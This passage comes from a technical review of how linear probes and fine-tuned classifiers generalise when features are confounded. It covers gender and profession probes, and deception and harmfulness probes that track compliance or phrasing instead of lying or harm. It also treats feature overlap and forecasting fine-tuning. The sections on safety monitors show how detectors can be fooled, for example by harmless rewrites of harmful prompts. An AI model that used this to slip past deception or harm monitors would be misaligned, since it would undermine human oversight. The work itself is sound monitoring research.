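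The sign of a gap can also be misleading. In 15.7% of the classes, networks did worse when the spurious feature was present. They were 54.2 percentage points less accurate on pictures of car wheels that showed the car's body prominently, presumably because the body is also evidence for the car classes. With many classes, a feature that contributes a lot to one class's score doesn't necessarily lead the network to predict that class, since it may contribute even more to another's. This is largely not a problem with two classes and one score, as in the 2026 study.

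### Gender and profession in biographies

The image experiments concern imperfect correlations, but Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied a similar method to text in which gender and profession were perfectly confounded. They selected male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, and trained linear probes to distinguish the two classes using activations from two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They then tested the probes on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

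On this balanced test, the Pythia probe's labels matched profession 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that the probe was almost always right in the two training cells and followed gender about 75% of the time in the two held-out cells. The same calculation implies that Gemma's probe followed gender about 64% of the time in the held-out cells.

To find out what the probes relied on, Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, whose features people can often interpret. They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the probe's output. The estimate is roughly the feature's activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that feature, which generalizes activation times weight to features in earlier layers. They found 67 important features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. They inspected these by hand and removed 55 from Pythia and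 43 from Gemma that they judged irrelevant to profession, mostly because the features concerned gender.

| Probe | Pythia: accuracy on profession | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: accuracy on profession | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Removed, then retrained on the confounded data | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
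| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

"Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Retraining on the confounded data didn't bring the gender bias back. This fits the additive model, in which even a probe trained on confounded data points along profession when the vector for gender is close to zero.

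The method required examples from the held-out cells only to check the result. This is an advantage over the forecast from activation size, which so far depends on all four cells. Training a linear probe also takes little compute, so there is often little reason to forecast the result instead of training the probe and checking. A forecast is more useful when training takes a lot of compute or data is hard to collect.

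A later informal check of the Pythia probe found that much of the improvement came from features of individual words. Ten of the 55 features belong to the embedding layer, where an activation depends only on the token itself. Removing only these ten gave an accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. The check also found that deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies before training was a simpler remedy. A probe on an early layer then reached 93.7%.

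Bias in Bios is thus an easy case because a few words carry most of the unwanted signal, and a developer could delete them without interpreting the model. When the confounded features are sycophancy and a user's need for validation, there is no short list of words to delete.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues give a preliminary example closer to safety monitoring in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained a classifier on sparse features to separate harmful prompts about biology from harmless ones. The classifier gave a large weight towards "harmless" to a feature for academic formatting instructions, such as a request for italic headers. In the synthetic training data, these instructions appeared mostly in harmless prompts. Removing the feature and retraining lowered performance on several test sets, probably because they contained the same correlation. Ordinary test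 accuracy would therefore have favoured keeping the feature, even though the classifier's reliance on it was visible in the weights.

### Deception and harmfulness probes that follow something else

Since lying and harmfulness rank near the bottom in the 2026 study, probes for them should often follow a feature that accompanies them in training. Several recent tests found this, but none measured activation sizes, so they can't show whether size would have predicted which feature the probe followed.

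The most direct case comes from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). One of the probes it examines was trained on conversations in which a user asks Llama 3.3 70B to state a fact and the reply is either true or false. Only the true replies comply with the request, so truth and compliance are perfectly confounded.

Von Klinski and colleagues separated the two by asking simple questions that specified a format for the answer, then pairing a correct answer in the wrong format with an incorrect answer in the right format. The probe's AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones was 0.105, so it usually scored the false answer higher. Most of the other published probes they tested also scored far below chance. The one exception scored 0.956, but it is hard to count as a success because its scores were reversed in other tests.

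They then trained a new probe on similar data plus questions for which the system prompt required the wrong answer. This filled the two missing cells of the grid, true answers that disobeyed the prompt and false answers that obeyed it. All answers were labelled by whether they were true. The new probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the formatting test and 0.976 on replies under prompts that told the model to play characters such as a flat-earther. The second result is more impressive because the training data contained no such characters.

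Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, a different probe did almost perfectly on the tests for compliance, answer likelihood and the character's beliefs, but its AUROC was 0.171 on true and false replies under the same character prompt.

Harmfulness probes show a similar weakness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions, and the probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sources. The researchers then replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. The structure caused most of these errors, since accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100% when the researchers paraphrased the harmless prompts to remove it.

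The harmless rewrites fill only one of the two held-out cells. The other would contain harmful requests in ordinary phrasing. The closest evidence for that cell is a test on two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts, in which probes trained on other collections recognised between 0% and 43% of the prompts. This is consistent with the probes relying on phrasing, but the collections also differ in other ways.

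Instructing a model to lie creates another confound, between lying and having received the instruction. In Kumar's main dataset, the model answered correctly 29% to 41% of the time when instructed to lie. The probes ranked these truthful answers as deceptive just as reliably as the lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. But the training labels also counted the truthful answers as deceptive, so only the instruction predicted the labels perfectly. The result therefore doesn't show which feature the probes would follow if both were equally predictive.

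Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) interpret such probes more favourably in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, and conclude that the instructions capture an intention to deceive. We would also expect a figure like this if the probes were detecting the instructions themselves. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, reports that existing deception probes often give false positives on honest text that involves sarcasm or recital. A probe that detected only the intention to deceive shouldn't react to either.

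A probe can fail even when the activations contain the intended feature. Kumar's probes lost much of their accuracy when the model answered in unusual styles, such as pirate talk or slang, and at 27 billion parameters they fell to chance. After he added four styles to the training data, the average AUROC on four other styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest one. The activations therefore contained a usable signal that the probes had not learned from the narrower training data.

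## Overlap between the two features' directions

Activation size measures how far a feature moves a model's activations, but not in which direction. Two features overlap if they move the activations in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The sign depends on which value of each feature counts as having it. If "confident" and "happy" have a cosine of 0.6, "hedged" and "happy" have a cosine of −0.6.

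In the additive model, the angle between the two features cancels out of the held-out score, so overlap should not affect which feature a linear probe follows. It is still worth studying because a 2026 workshop paper claims that overlap reveals when a language model has come to depend on a shortcut. Also, in the feature-strength study, reversing the pairing of two features sometimes changed the winner, mostly when the features overlapped.

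### Two measures that can disagree

A feature's direction can mean either of two things. It can be the activation difference, which is how the activations move when the feature changes, or it can be the weight vector of a linear probe trained to detect the feature. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call the first a "pattern" and the second a "filter", following a distinction from neuroimaging. For a least-squares probe, the two are related by

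*w* ∝ Σ⁻¹*δ*,

where *w* is the probe's weight vector, *δ* is the activation difference and Σ describes how much the activations vary in each direction. The two directions always agree if the activations vary equally in every direction. Otherwise, the probe gives less weight to directions in which passages vary a lot for other reasons.

A second feature can make a probe's direction differ from that of the feature it is meant to detect. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) gives the example of a probe for true statements, trained on data that also vary in another feature whose direction is not perpendicular to truth's. If the probe pointed exactly along truth, changes in the other feature would change its output, so logistic regression tilts the probe away from that feature. The difference between the average representations of true and false statements is not tilted in this way.

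An invented example shows how much this can matter. Let features A and B each move the activations by 1 unit either way from the baseline, with a cosine of 0.6 between their activation differences, and let all four cells be equally common. Passages also vary randomly, by the same amount in every direction. We then train one least-squares probe for A and another for B:

| Standard deviation of the random variation | Cosine between activation differences | Cosine between probe directions |
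|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.59 |

When there is a lot of random variation, each probe points almost along its own feature's activation difference. When there is very little, B is the main source of error for the A probe, and A for the B probe, so each probe leans away from the other feature. The same two features can therefore seem to overlap strongly, hardly at all, or negatively.

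In real language models, the two directions for a single feature are often close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them for two features in a Llama and a Qwen model. The average cosines were 0.99 and 0.98 for compassion, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty. The 0.80 came from the case where the two classes were hardest to separate.

Even when each probe has a high cosine with its feature's activation difference, the overlap between the probes can differ from the overlap between the activation differences. A cosine of 0.98 is an angle of about 11 degrees. If the two activation differences are perpendicular and each probe is 11 degrees away from its own, the cosine between the probes can be anywhere from −0.39 to 0.39. If each probe's cosine with its activation difference is 0.80, the range is −0.96 to 0.96.

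Probe directions also depend on choices unrelated to the features. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) inserted artificial features, such as a timestamp, into images and compared each image's activations with and without them. In every convolutional layer of VGG16, the difference between class averages matched the resulting change in activations better than a classifier's weights did, although the classifier separated the images better. The classifier's direction also changed with the scaling of the activations and the strength of the penalty on large weights.

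Neither measure works on data where the features are correlated. If 90% of passages with A also have B, and 90% of passages without A also lack B, the measured activation difference for A is 2(*u* + 0.8*v*) instead of 2*u*. Two perpendicular features of equal size would then have a measured cosine of 0.98. With perfect confounding, both measured differences are 2(*u* + *v*), so the cosine is 1 whatever the true angle. Probes have a similar problem. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that probes often classify a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that merely correlate with it.

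The choice of direction can affect how well it detects or changes a model's behaviour. In *The Geometry of Truth*, adding the difference between class averages to the activations of false statements moved LLaMA-2-13B's answers 77% of the way towards its answers for true statements. The logistic regression direction moved them only 13% of the way, although the two probes were similarly accurate. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58% and 55%. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found that logistic regression was better for detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference between averages was better for inducing them. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, which they attribute partly to the data.

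Fel and colleagues tested the choice on perfectly confounded features, training an image classifier on waterbirds that always appeared over water and land birds that always appeared over land. To find the direction of the background, they used 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, without labels for the type of bird. They then penalised the classifier for relying on that direction. With the image network's weights fixed, the worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier rose above 95%. In a companion experiment, they penalised the direction that best *detects* the background, and worst-group accuracy was only about 61%. The activations barely move along that direction, so the classifier could still use the background through other directions.

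Activation differences are the natural choice for predicting what a strongly penalised linear probe will do, because the additive model uses them.

### What overlap changes in the additive model

As before, let *u* have length 3 and *v* length 2, and let the probe point along the difference between the two class averages. The held-out score is ‖*u*‖² − ‖*v*‖² = 5, whatever the angle. The score of an average training passage does depend on the angle. It is

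‖*u* + *v*‖² = ‖*u*‖² + ‖*v*‖² + 2*u* · *v*

on the diagonal, where A accompanies B. On the antidiagonal, the last term is subtracted instead. With a cosine of 0.6, *u* · *v* is 3 × 2 × 0.6 = 3.6, which gives the following scores:

| Cosine and orientation | Training score | Held-out score | Held-out margin if training passages get 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, either orientation | 13 | 5 | 3.8 nats |
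| 0.6, diagonal | 20.2 | 5 | 2.5 nats |
| 0.6, antidiagonal | 5.8 | 5 | 8.6 nats |

On the diagonal, the two features push the activations in similar directions, so the training classes are far apart. On the antidiagonal, they partly cancel, so the classes are close together. The probe must then scale up its scores more to reach the same confidence on the training data, which also enlarges the held-out margin. Overlap may therefore change how decisively a probe follows the winning feature without changing which feature wins.

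The size of this effect depends on the penalty on the probe's weights. If the penalty is so strong that the weights stay close to zero, the probe never reaches 10 nats on the training data. Its scores are multiplied by nearly the same number in both orientations, so the margins are nearly equal. If the penalty is weak, training continues until both probes are confident about the training passages, and the antidiagonal margin can approach 3.5 times the diagonal margin (20.2 / 5.8).

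When the cosine exceeds two thirds in this example, the antidiagonal training score falls below 5. The probe would then be more confident about the held-out passages than about those it was trained on. In each held-out passage the two features push in similar directions, so the passage lies further from the boundary than the training passages do.

All of this is derived from the model, not measured. The feature-strength study's contests would allow a direct test, because they cover both orientations of every pair. If the model is right, probe margins should be larger on the antidiagonal for pairs with a positive cosine and on the diagonal for pairs with a negative cosine. A general measure of how well strengths predict margins can't show this, because opposite errors in the two orientations may cancel.

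### Overlap as a warning sign during fine-tuning

The additive model treats the activations as fixed, but fine-tuning changes them. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes tracking overlap while this happens. The work comes from a student research workshop and uses two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, each fine-tuned with three shortcuts:

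- **Capitals.** In film reviews classified as positive or negative, negative reviews are in capitals and positive ones in lower case.
- **Speaker prefix.** Positive reviews begin with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:".
- **Shared words.** The task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, and pairs with many words in common are mostly labelled as implications.

Singh added the first two artificially, while the third is a well-known weakness of models trained on this task. Singh varied the share of training examples that fit the shortcut, up to 99% for the film reviews and 100% for the shared words. The main comparisons use 99%, so the features are not quite perfectly confounded.

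After every tenth of the training, Singh averaged the activations over each text's tokens and trained two logistic regression probes per layer, one for the task label and one for the shortcut. *Correlation-Dependent Representational Entanglement* (CDRE) is the absolute cosine between the two probes' weight vectors:

CDRE = |cos(*w*(task), *w*(shortcut))|.

The hypothesis is that a shortcut does little harm while its direction is separate from the task's direction, even if a probe can easily detect the shortcut. Harm should appear when the two directions align in the later layers.

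To measure harm, Singh subtracted a model's accuracy on test data without a useful shortcut from its accuracy on data where the shortcut always fits. At 99% prevalence, with CDRE read from the plotted curves for the later layers, the results were:

| Shortcut | Llama: accuracy gap | Llama: CDRE | Gemma: accuracy gap | Gemma: CDRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 51 points | 0.26–0.28 | 39 points | 0.31–0.34 |
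| Speaker prefix | 30 points | 0.09–0.15 | 15 points | 0.08–0.14 |
| Shared words | 15 points | 0.10–0.15 | 11 points | 0.06–0.11 |

The capitals shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews the most. Llama's accuracy fell from 93.2% with no shortcut in training to 49.0%, about chance, and Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. The capitals also had the highest CDRE in both models, which is the best evidence for the hypothesis.

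The capitals had high CDRE and large losses in accuracy, but the pattern is much weaker for the other two shortcuts, which had lower CDRE. On Llama, the speaker prefix reduced accuracy twice as much as the shared words did, at about the same CDRE. Even for the capitals, the model with the higher CDRE had the smaller gap. Singh treats the speaker prefix as a shortcut that is easy to detect but mostly harmless. That describes Gemma reasonably well, but not Llama, which lost 30 points of accuracy.

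The accuracy gap is also only indirectly related to a classifier's commitment in a held-out cell. The test reviews for the speaker prefix have no prefix, so nothing in them conflicts with the sentiment. A model could label most of them correctly and still follow the prefix whenever a positive review began with "Speaker 2:". The test for capitals is closer to a conflict test, because a negative review in lower case has the typography of a positive one.

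### Does penalising overlap help?

Singh then added a penalty to the training loss that discourages alignment between the task and shortcut directions. The comparison includes *Just Train Twice*, an earlier method that trains a model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains again with extra weight on them. These are the accuracies on data without a useful shortcut, again at 99% prevalence:

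| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary training | With the CDRE penalty | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Shared words | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Shared words | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |

The penalty helped with the capitals and the shared words but not with the speaker prefix. Singh argues that CDRE predicts this, because the prefix and task directions were already almost perpendicular in these runs, with final values of 0.007 for Llama and 0.009 for Gemma. Just Train Twice upweights the examples its first model gets wrong, and there were few of these. For Llama with capitals, the first model made only 7 errors on 10,000 training examples.

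These figures may be unreliable. All four improvements are exactly 10.0 points, and both changes for the speaker prefix are exactly −0.2, but nothing in the method explains why different models and tasks would give identical gains. The evidence on variation between runs is also unclear, since the methods section gives a single random seed for all experiments, while an appendix shows curves for three more seeds under the heading "illustrative".

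These results also can't be combined with the earlier accuracy gaps, because the experiments that tracked CDRE on film reviews used 2,000 training examples and the comparison of training methods used 10,000. With capitals and ordinary training, Llama's accuracy is 49.0% with 2,000 examples and 69.6% with 10,000, a difference twice as large as the benefit of the penalty. The larger training set may explain this, because the 1% of examples without the shortcut amounts to 100 instead of 20, and the feature-strength study found that the number of counterexamples matters more than their share. But Gemma's accuracy barely differed, at 60.2% and 61.2%.

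CDRE is no more stable. For the speaker prefix, it was roughly 0.1 in the first set and below 0.01 in the second. For capitals, Gemma had the higher value in the first set and Llama in the second (0.28 against 0.23). This is unsurprising because CDRE is based on probe directions. On film reviews, Singh trained the tracking probes on at most 100 examples, and the activations have more than a thousand dimensions. Many directions can separate so few points, and the penalty on the probe's weights largely determines which one training produces.

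The makeup of the probe set can also affect the measured alignment. Singh describes the set as balanced, with an even mix of examples with and without the shortcut. If half of the negative reviews were in capitals and none of the positive ones were, capitals would still be correlated with the label, and some of the measured alignment would come from the data instead of the model.

Even a stable version of CDRE would diagnose reliance more than forecast it. Singh measures it after training has begun, when the model's activations may already reflect the shortcut. If a classifier's answer depends on capitals, changing the capitals has to move its final activations along the direction that separates the labels. High CDRE in the later layers may therefore result from reliance on the shortcut rather than cause it. Testing CDRE as a forecast would require measuring it before the first training step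 and checking whether it predicts the losses on shortcuts that weren't used to develop it.

Testing the model's answers directly is also a simpler alternative to using CDRE as a warning during training. CDRE requires labelled examples in which the shortcut and the task can be separated, and the same examples can be used for the direct test. The penalty requires similar examples throughout training, but the ordinary training it was compared with did not include them. A fairer baseline would add those examples to the training data.

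### When reversing the pairing changes the winner

Feature strength is a single number per feature, so it predicts the same winner on the diagonal and the antidiagonal. For most pairs in the feature-strength study, the two orientations gave similar results, but there were clear exceptions among the fine-tuned models.

In the main example, one class contained confident, happy passages and the other hedged, sad ones. The fine-tuned model learned to classify by mood. With the pairing reversed, so that confident passages were sad and hedged ones happy, the model learned to classify by confidence. No pair of strengths can describe this, because mood would have to be both stronger and weaker than confidence. Happy versus sad isn't among the 37 features, so the study has no strength for mood that could show whether the two features were nearly tied.

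Some of the other exceptions involve features that a safety monitor would look for. Reversing the pairing changed which feature the classifier followed between sycophancy and hedging, between sycophancy and remarks in parentheses, and between arguing for a thesis and a planted string. Whether a detector follows sycophancy or hedging could therefore depend on whether the developer's sycophantic examples all happened to be confident and the honest ones hedged, or the reverse.

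Reversals were more common when the two features overlapped in activation space. But some overlapping pairs gave nearly the same result in both orientations, so overlap does not reliably predict reversals. A search for other explanations was inconclusive. Overlap also did not predict the cell gap.

Some of the reversals may be due to chance. When two features are closely matched, retraining a model on the same data sometimes changes the winner, so a single run in each orientation isn't enough to distinguish a real effect of the pairing from ordinary variation. Repeating each orientation with several random seeds would settle this for individual pairs. A stronger test of overlap would be to use it to predict the difference between the two margins for every pair, including pairs whose winner doesn't change, and to check the predictions on pairs left out of the fit.

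Probes almost never showed such reversals. There is a simple reason to expect this from a probe that compares distances to the two class averages. Its margin is proportional to

(difference between the training averages) · (difference between the held-out averages).

Reversing the pairing swaps the training cells with the held-out cells, and a dot product is the same in either order. This holds even if the features aren't additive. Rescaling can make the probe more decisive in one orientation, as in the additive model, but it can't change the sign of the margin.

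A probe that adapts to the variation within each class is less constrained, because that variation can differ between the two pairs of cells. The feature it follows could change when the two features are nearly tied. The argument does not hold at all for fine-tuned models, because training on the diagonal can change the activations differently from training on the antidiagonal.

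## Why the prediction weakens for fine-tuned models

Activation size predicts a feature's strength well for passage-averaged probes, but less well for fully fine-tuned models. Across the 37 features in the feature-strength study, the rank correlation between activation size and fine-tuned strength was 0.63. Training a probe on the same pair of features doesn't improve the prediction much either. The probe's margin had a correlation of 0.52 with the fine-tuned model's margin, so it accounts for only about 27% of the variation.

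Strengths fitted to other fine-tuned contests still predicted more than 92% of left-out winners, so the features have a fairly stable order under fine-tuning too. This order differs from the one for probes, and the author couldn't identify what determines it. Part of the explanation is probably that fine-tuning, unlike training a probe, can change both the activations and which tokens the model draws on for its answer.

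### Marks that occupy only a few tokens

The largest mismatches involve triggers, such as planted strings. Many triggers are much stronger under fine-tuning than their activation size suggests. The author guesses that fine-tuned models attend to marks that averaging over the passage dilutes.

A language model uses attention to move information between tokens. In every layer, each token receives a weighted sum of information from itself and the tokens before it, with weights computed from the activations. The planted string in the earlier example is 5 tokens out of 200, so it makes up only 2.5% of the average, but attention at the decision token could give it half of the total weight. Fine-tuning can raise this share further because it trains the parameters used to compute the weights.

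If this is right, activation differences at the decision token should predict fine-tuned strength better than passage averages do. They did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.63. The approximate 95% intervals are wide (0.72 to 0.92 and 0.37 to 0.80) because there are only 37 features, but the same pattern appeared with probes on other models. Decision-token probes on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B predicted the fine-tuned ranking of Qwen3-1.7B with correlations of 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for passage-averaged probes.

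*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found a similar pattern in models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. When overlap was measured at the last token of the prompt, the more the activations for training prompts and evaluation prompts overlapped, the more similarly they shifted after fine-tuning. All of the experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so the results may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

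The decision-token result is promising, but it is a correlation with strengths already known from dozens of contests. Nobody has used decision-token activations to forecast the margins of a feature left out of every contest. The measurement probably also depends on the prompt, because activations at that token reflect the question as well as the passage.

### Fine-tuning changes the activations

Even at the right token, a measurement made before training describes the original model's activations, which fine-tuning can change. The diagonal linear networks that Anguita and colleagues analyse show how this can reverse a forecast. In the earlier example, two inputs were always equal in the fine-tuning data, and pretraining alone decided which one the network relied on more. The theorem also covers confounded inputs of different sizes. If input *d* has size *a*_d in the fine-tuning data, its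 contribution to the output is proportional to

*a*_d √*k*_d sinh(*M a*_d),

where √*k*_d is the number that pretraining assigns to the input, as before, and *M* takes whatever value makes the contributions add up to the correct label. The function sinh is nearly a straight line for small values and grows exponentially for large ones.

Suppose that √*k* is four times as large for A as for B, but B is 1.5 times as large as A in the fine-tuning data. With a label of 1, the contributions are:

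| √*k* for A | √*k* for B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.004 | 0.001 | 17% | 83% |

Pretraining favours A by a factor of four in every row. In the first row, the hidden weights hardly change relative to their initial size, and the network follows A. In the last row, the hidden weights start out very small and have to grow a lot. This growth strongly favours B, the larger input, so the network follows B. Knowing only that pretraining favours A is therefore not enough to predict which feature the network will follow.

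Anguita and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. The more strongly a network is biased toward solutions that use few inputs, which they treat as a sign that it is learning features anew, the less its penalty on each input can depend on pretraining. These networks are much simpler than language models, so the example shows only that fine-tuning can overturn a pretrained bias, not how often it does.

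Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied how representations change in small Transformers. They pretrained 278 models on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a string of characters, so the models had to infer the map. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the generalisation test mixed the two groups.

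Most models learned the fine-tuning task well, with a median accuracy of 89% on new examples of the same kind, but few generalised to mixed groups. Models whose parameters changed less tended to generalise better (correlation −0.40). When Yang and Park penalised changes to the representation, accuracy on the fine-tuning task ranged from 10% to 86%, and only models with a suitable representation learned it. Without the penalty, the other models had apparently fitted the task by changing their representations.

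The same penalty, which limits how much fine-tuning changes the activations, could test this explanation on confounded features. If those changes weaken the prediction, activation size should better predict which feature the classifier follows when the penalty is applied.

### What moves each classifier

The feature-strength study also changed the passages, the prompt and the model, and fine-tuned models responded more than probes did to all three.

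Rewriting passages to make the losing feature more extreme shifted probes by only 0.22 nats, but it moved fine-tuned models towards that feature by about 3.7 nats on average over 380 pairs. This rewriting was possible for 33 of the features; text in capitals, for example, can't become more capitalised. The fine-tuned models moved 2.2 nats in well-separated contests, 4.4 in moderately close ones and 6.7 in near-ties. The rewriting changed the winner in 58% of near-ties, but not in decisive contests.

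If the author retrained the models on the rewritten passages, some of the changes in near-ties may be noise, because retraining alone can change which feature wins a close contest. The author always intensified the feature that had lost, so a second run would tend to favour it even if intensity had no effect. Noise matters less in well-separated contests, and the shift there was still about ten times as large as the average for probes.

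Another experiment named the intended feature in the prompt. For numerical density, the instruction was to classify the passage by how many specific figures it contained and ignore everything else, with the labels X and Y defined accordingly. The baseline was a neutral prompt of the same form. In the large majority of 1,326 combinations of a feature pair and a named feature, naming the feature moved the fine-tuned model towards it. Naming also usually helped when the model had been favouring the other feature, which is the case a developer cares about. The model followed some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, less when they were named, perhaps because there was little room for it to follow them more.

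A plausible explanation is that naming a feature in the instruction changes where training starts. If the model can already follow the instruction, it uses the named feature to label many training passages correctly from the outset. The loss is then small, which leaves little gradient for learning the other feature.

Naming barely changed the passage-averaged probe's results, even though the author put the instruction before the passage so the activations could reflect it. The author concludes that naming changes the model's answer without changing how it represents the passage. A decision-token probe might respond more, because the model must combine the instruction and the passage before it answers.

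Model size also made a difference. The safety-related features were stronger in Qwen3.6-27B, and although most still ranked low, naming worked well for all of them, including lying. The effects were again generally weaker for probes. Qwen3.6-27B is also from a newer generation of models, so size may not be the only reason for these differences.

Based on these results, the author suggests that a developer who can't remove a confound may do better with fine-tuning than with a probe. This is reasonable if the developer can describe the intended feature, since that requires no examples from the held-out cells. But the developer still has to test the model on passages where the features disagree to see whether fine-tuning worked.

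The ranking is also less reliable when more than two features compete. In the test with six features at once, agreement between probes and fine-tuned models fell by an amount that depended on which layer the probe used. Strengths from two-way comparisons therefore can't simply be reused for a classifier with many classes.

### Different results from the same data

When two features are about equally strong, a fine-tuned model often follows neither. In about 40% of such runs, the model learned to give almost every passage the same label with high confidence. In other cases, retraining on the same data changed which feature the model followed.

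This collapse is easy to detect from accuracy on ordinary confounded test data, which falls to about 50%. It is harder to recognise from the margin, because a collapsed model can have the same margin as a tie. For example, a model that always answers X with 8 nats of confidence has a commitment to language of 8 nats for Spanish prose and −8 for English code, so its margin is zero. If the author identified near-ties from the margins of single runs, some pairs may count as near-ties only because a run collapsed. The 40% would then overstate how often evenly matched features cause a collapse.

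Researchers have long known that equally accurate models can generalise differently. McCoy and colleagues showed this for BERT models that differed only in their random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples. Perfect confounding is an extreme case of a general problem that D'Amour and colleagues called *underspecification*, in which the data and the training method don't determine which of many equally accurate models training produces.

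Seeds can affect ordinary accuracy too. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on standard language tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 3.6 percentage points on COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning, but only about 0.3 on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing.

Yang and Park separated the effect of the pretraining seed from that of the fine-tuning seed. Their 278 models differed only in the pretraining seed and had nearly the same pretraining loss, yet accuracy on the mixed groups of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. They then fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less, except for models near the boundary between generalising and not generalising. This resembles the feature-strength study, where retraining matters mainly when the two features are closely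 matched.

A developer normally starts from one fixed pretrained model, so the effect of its pretraining seed is already present in its activations. A forecaster could in principle measure this effect, but a linear probe on the untuned models was only a weak guide to which ones would later generalise well. The top-ranked 10% of models included 7 of the 15 that did, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

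The fine-tuning seed sets a limit that no measurement of the data or the base model can overcome. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, express such limits in a formula. Let *R* be the result of fine-tuning, *I*_c what a forecaster knows after watching an amount *c* of training, and *I*_∞ a record of the whole run. The smallest possible average squared error is

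E[Var(*R* | *I*_∞)] + E[Var(*R* | *I*_c) − Var(*R* | *I*_∞)].

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even after observing the whole training run. For a margin on fixed test passages, this is practically zero because the finished model determines the margin. The second term is the uncertainty that more observation could remove. Before training, it includes all the variation between seeds.

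Suppose that language beats code by 5 nats in 60% of seeds and loses by 5 nats in the other 40%. The best forecast of language's margin is then 1 nat, with a typical error of about 4.9 nats, and it is right about the winner only 60% of the time. Better measurements of the two features can't improve this forecast.

However, seed variance can't explain most of the weakness of activation-based forecasts. Strengths fitted to other fine-tuned contests accounted for 74% of the variation in left-out margins, so random differences between runs can account for at most about 26%. Probe margins accounted for only 27%. Most of the gap between 27% and 74% must come from repeatable properties of fine-tuning that probes miss.

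Watching the start of training could reduce the remaining uncertainty. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combines a description of the data with measurements from a short trial run. Across more than 1,300 runs, it predicted the final performance of fine-tuned models better than earlier methods did. But performance on confounded data would be perfect whichever feature the model followed, so the trial run would have to include passages on which the features disagree. Even then, the early preference might not last, since some networks switch features later in training.

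### Forecasting traits and forecasting choices

Several recent projects try to forecast how fine-tuning will change a model's traits, such as sycophancy. The base model's activations could plausibly help. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for such traits, extracted early in pretraining, still change the finished model's behaviour when added to its activations.

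Much of the work with activations diagnoses changes instead of predicting them. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks a model's position along trait directions during training, using the last token of each of 115 neutral prompts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The difference on the first few tokens of random text often reveals what the fine-tuning was for.

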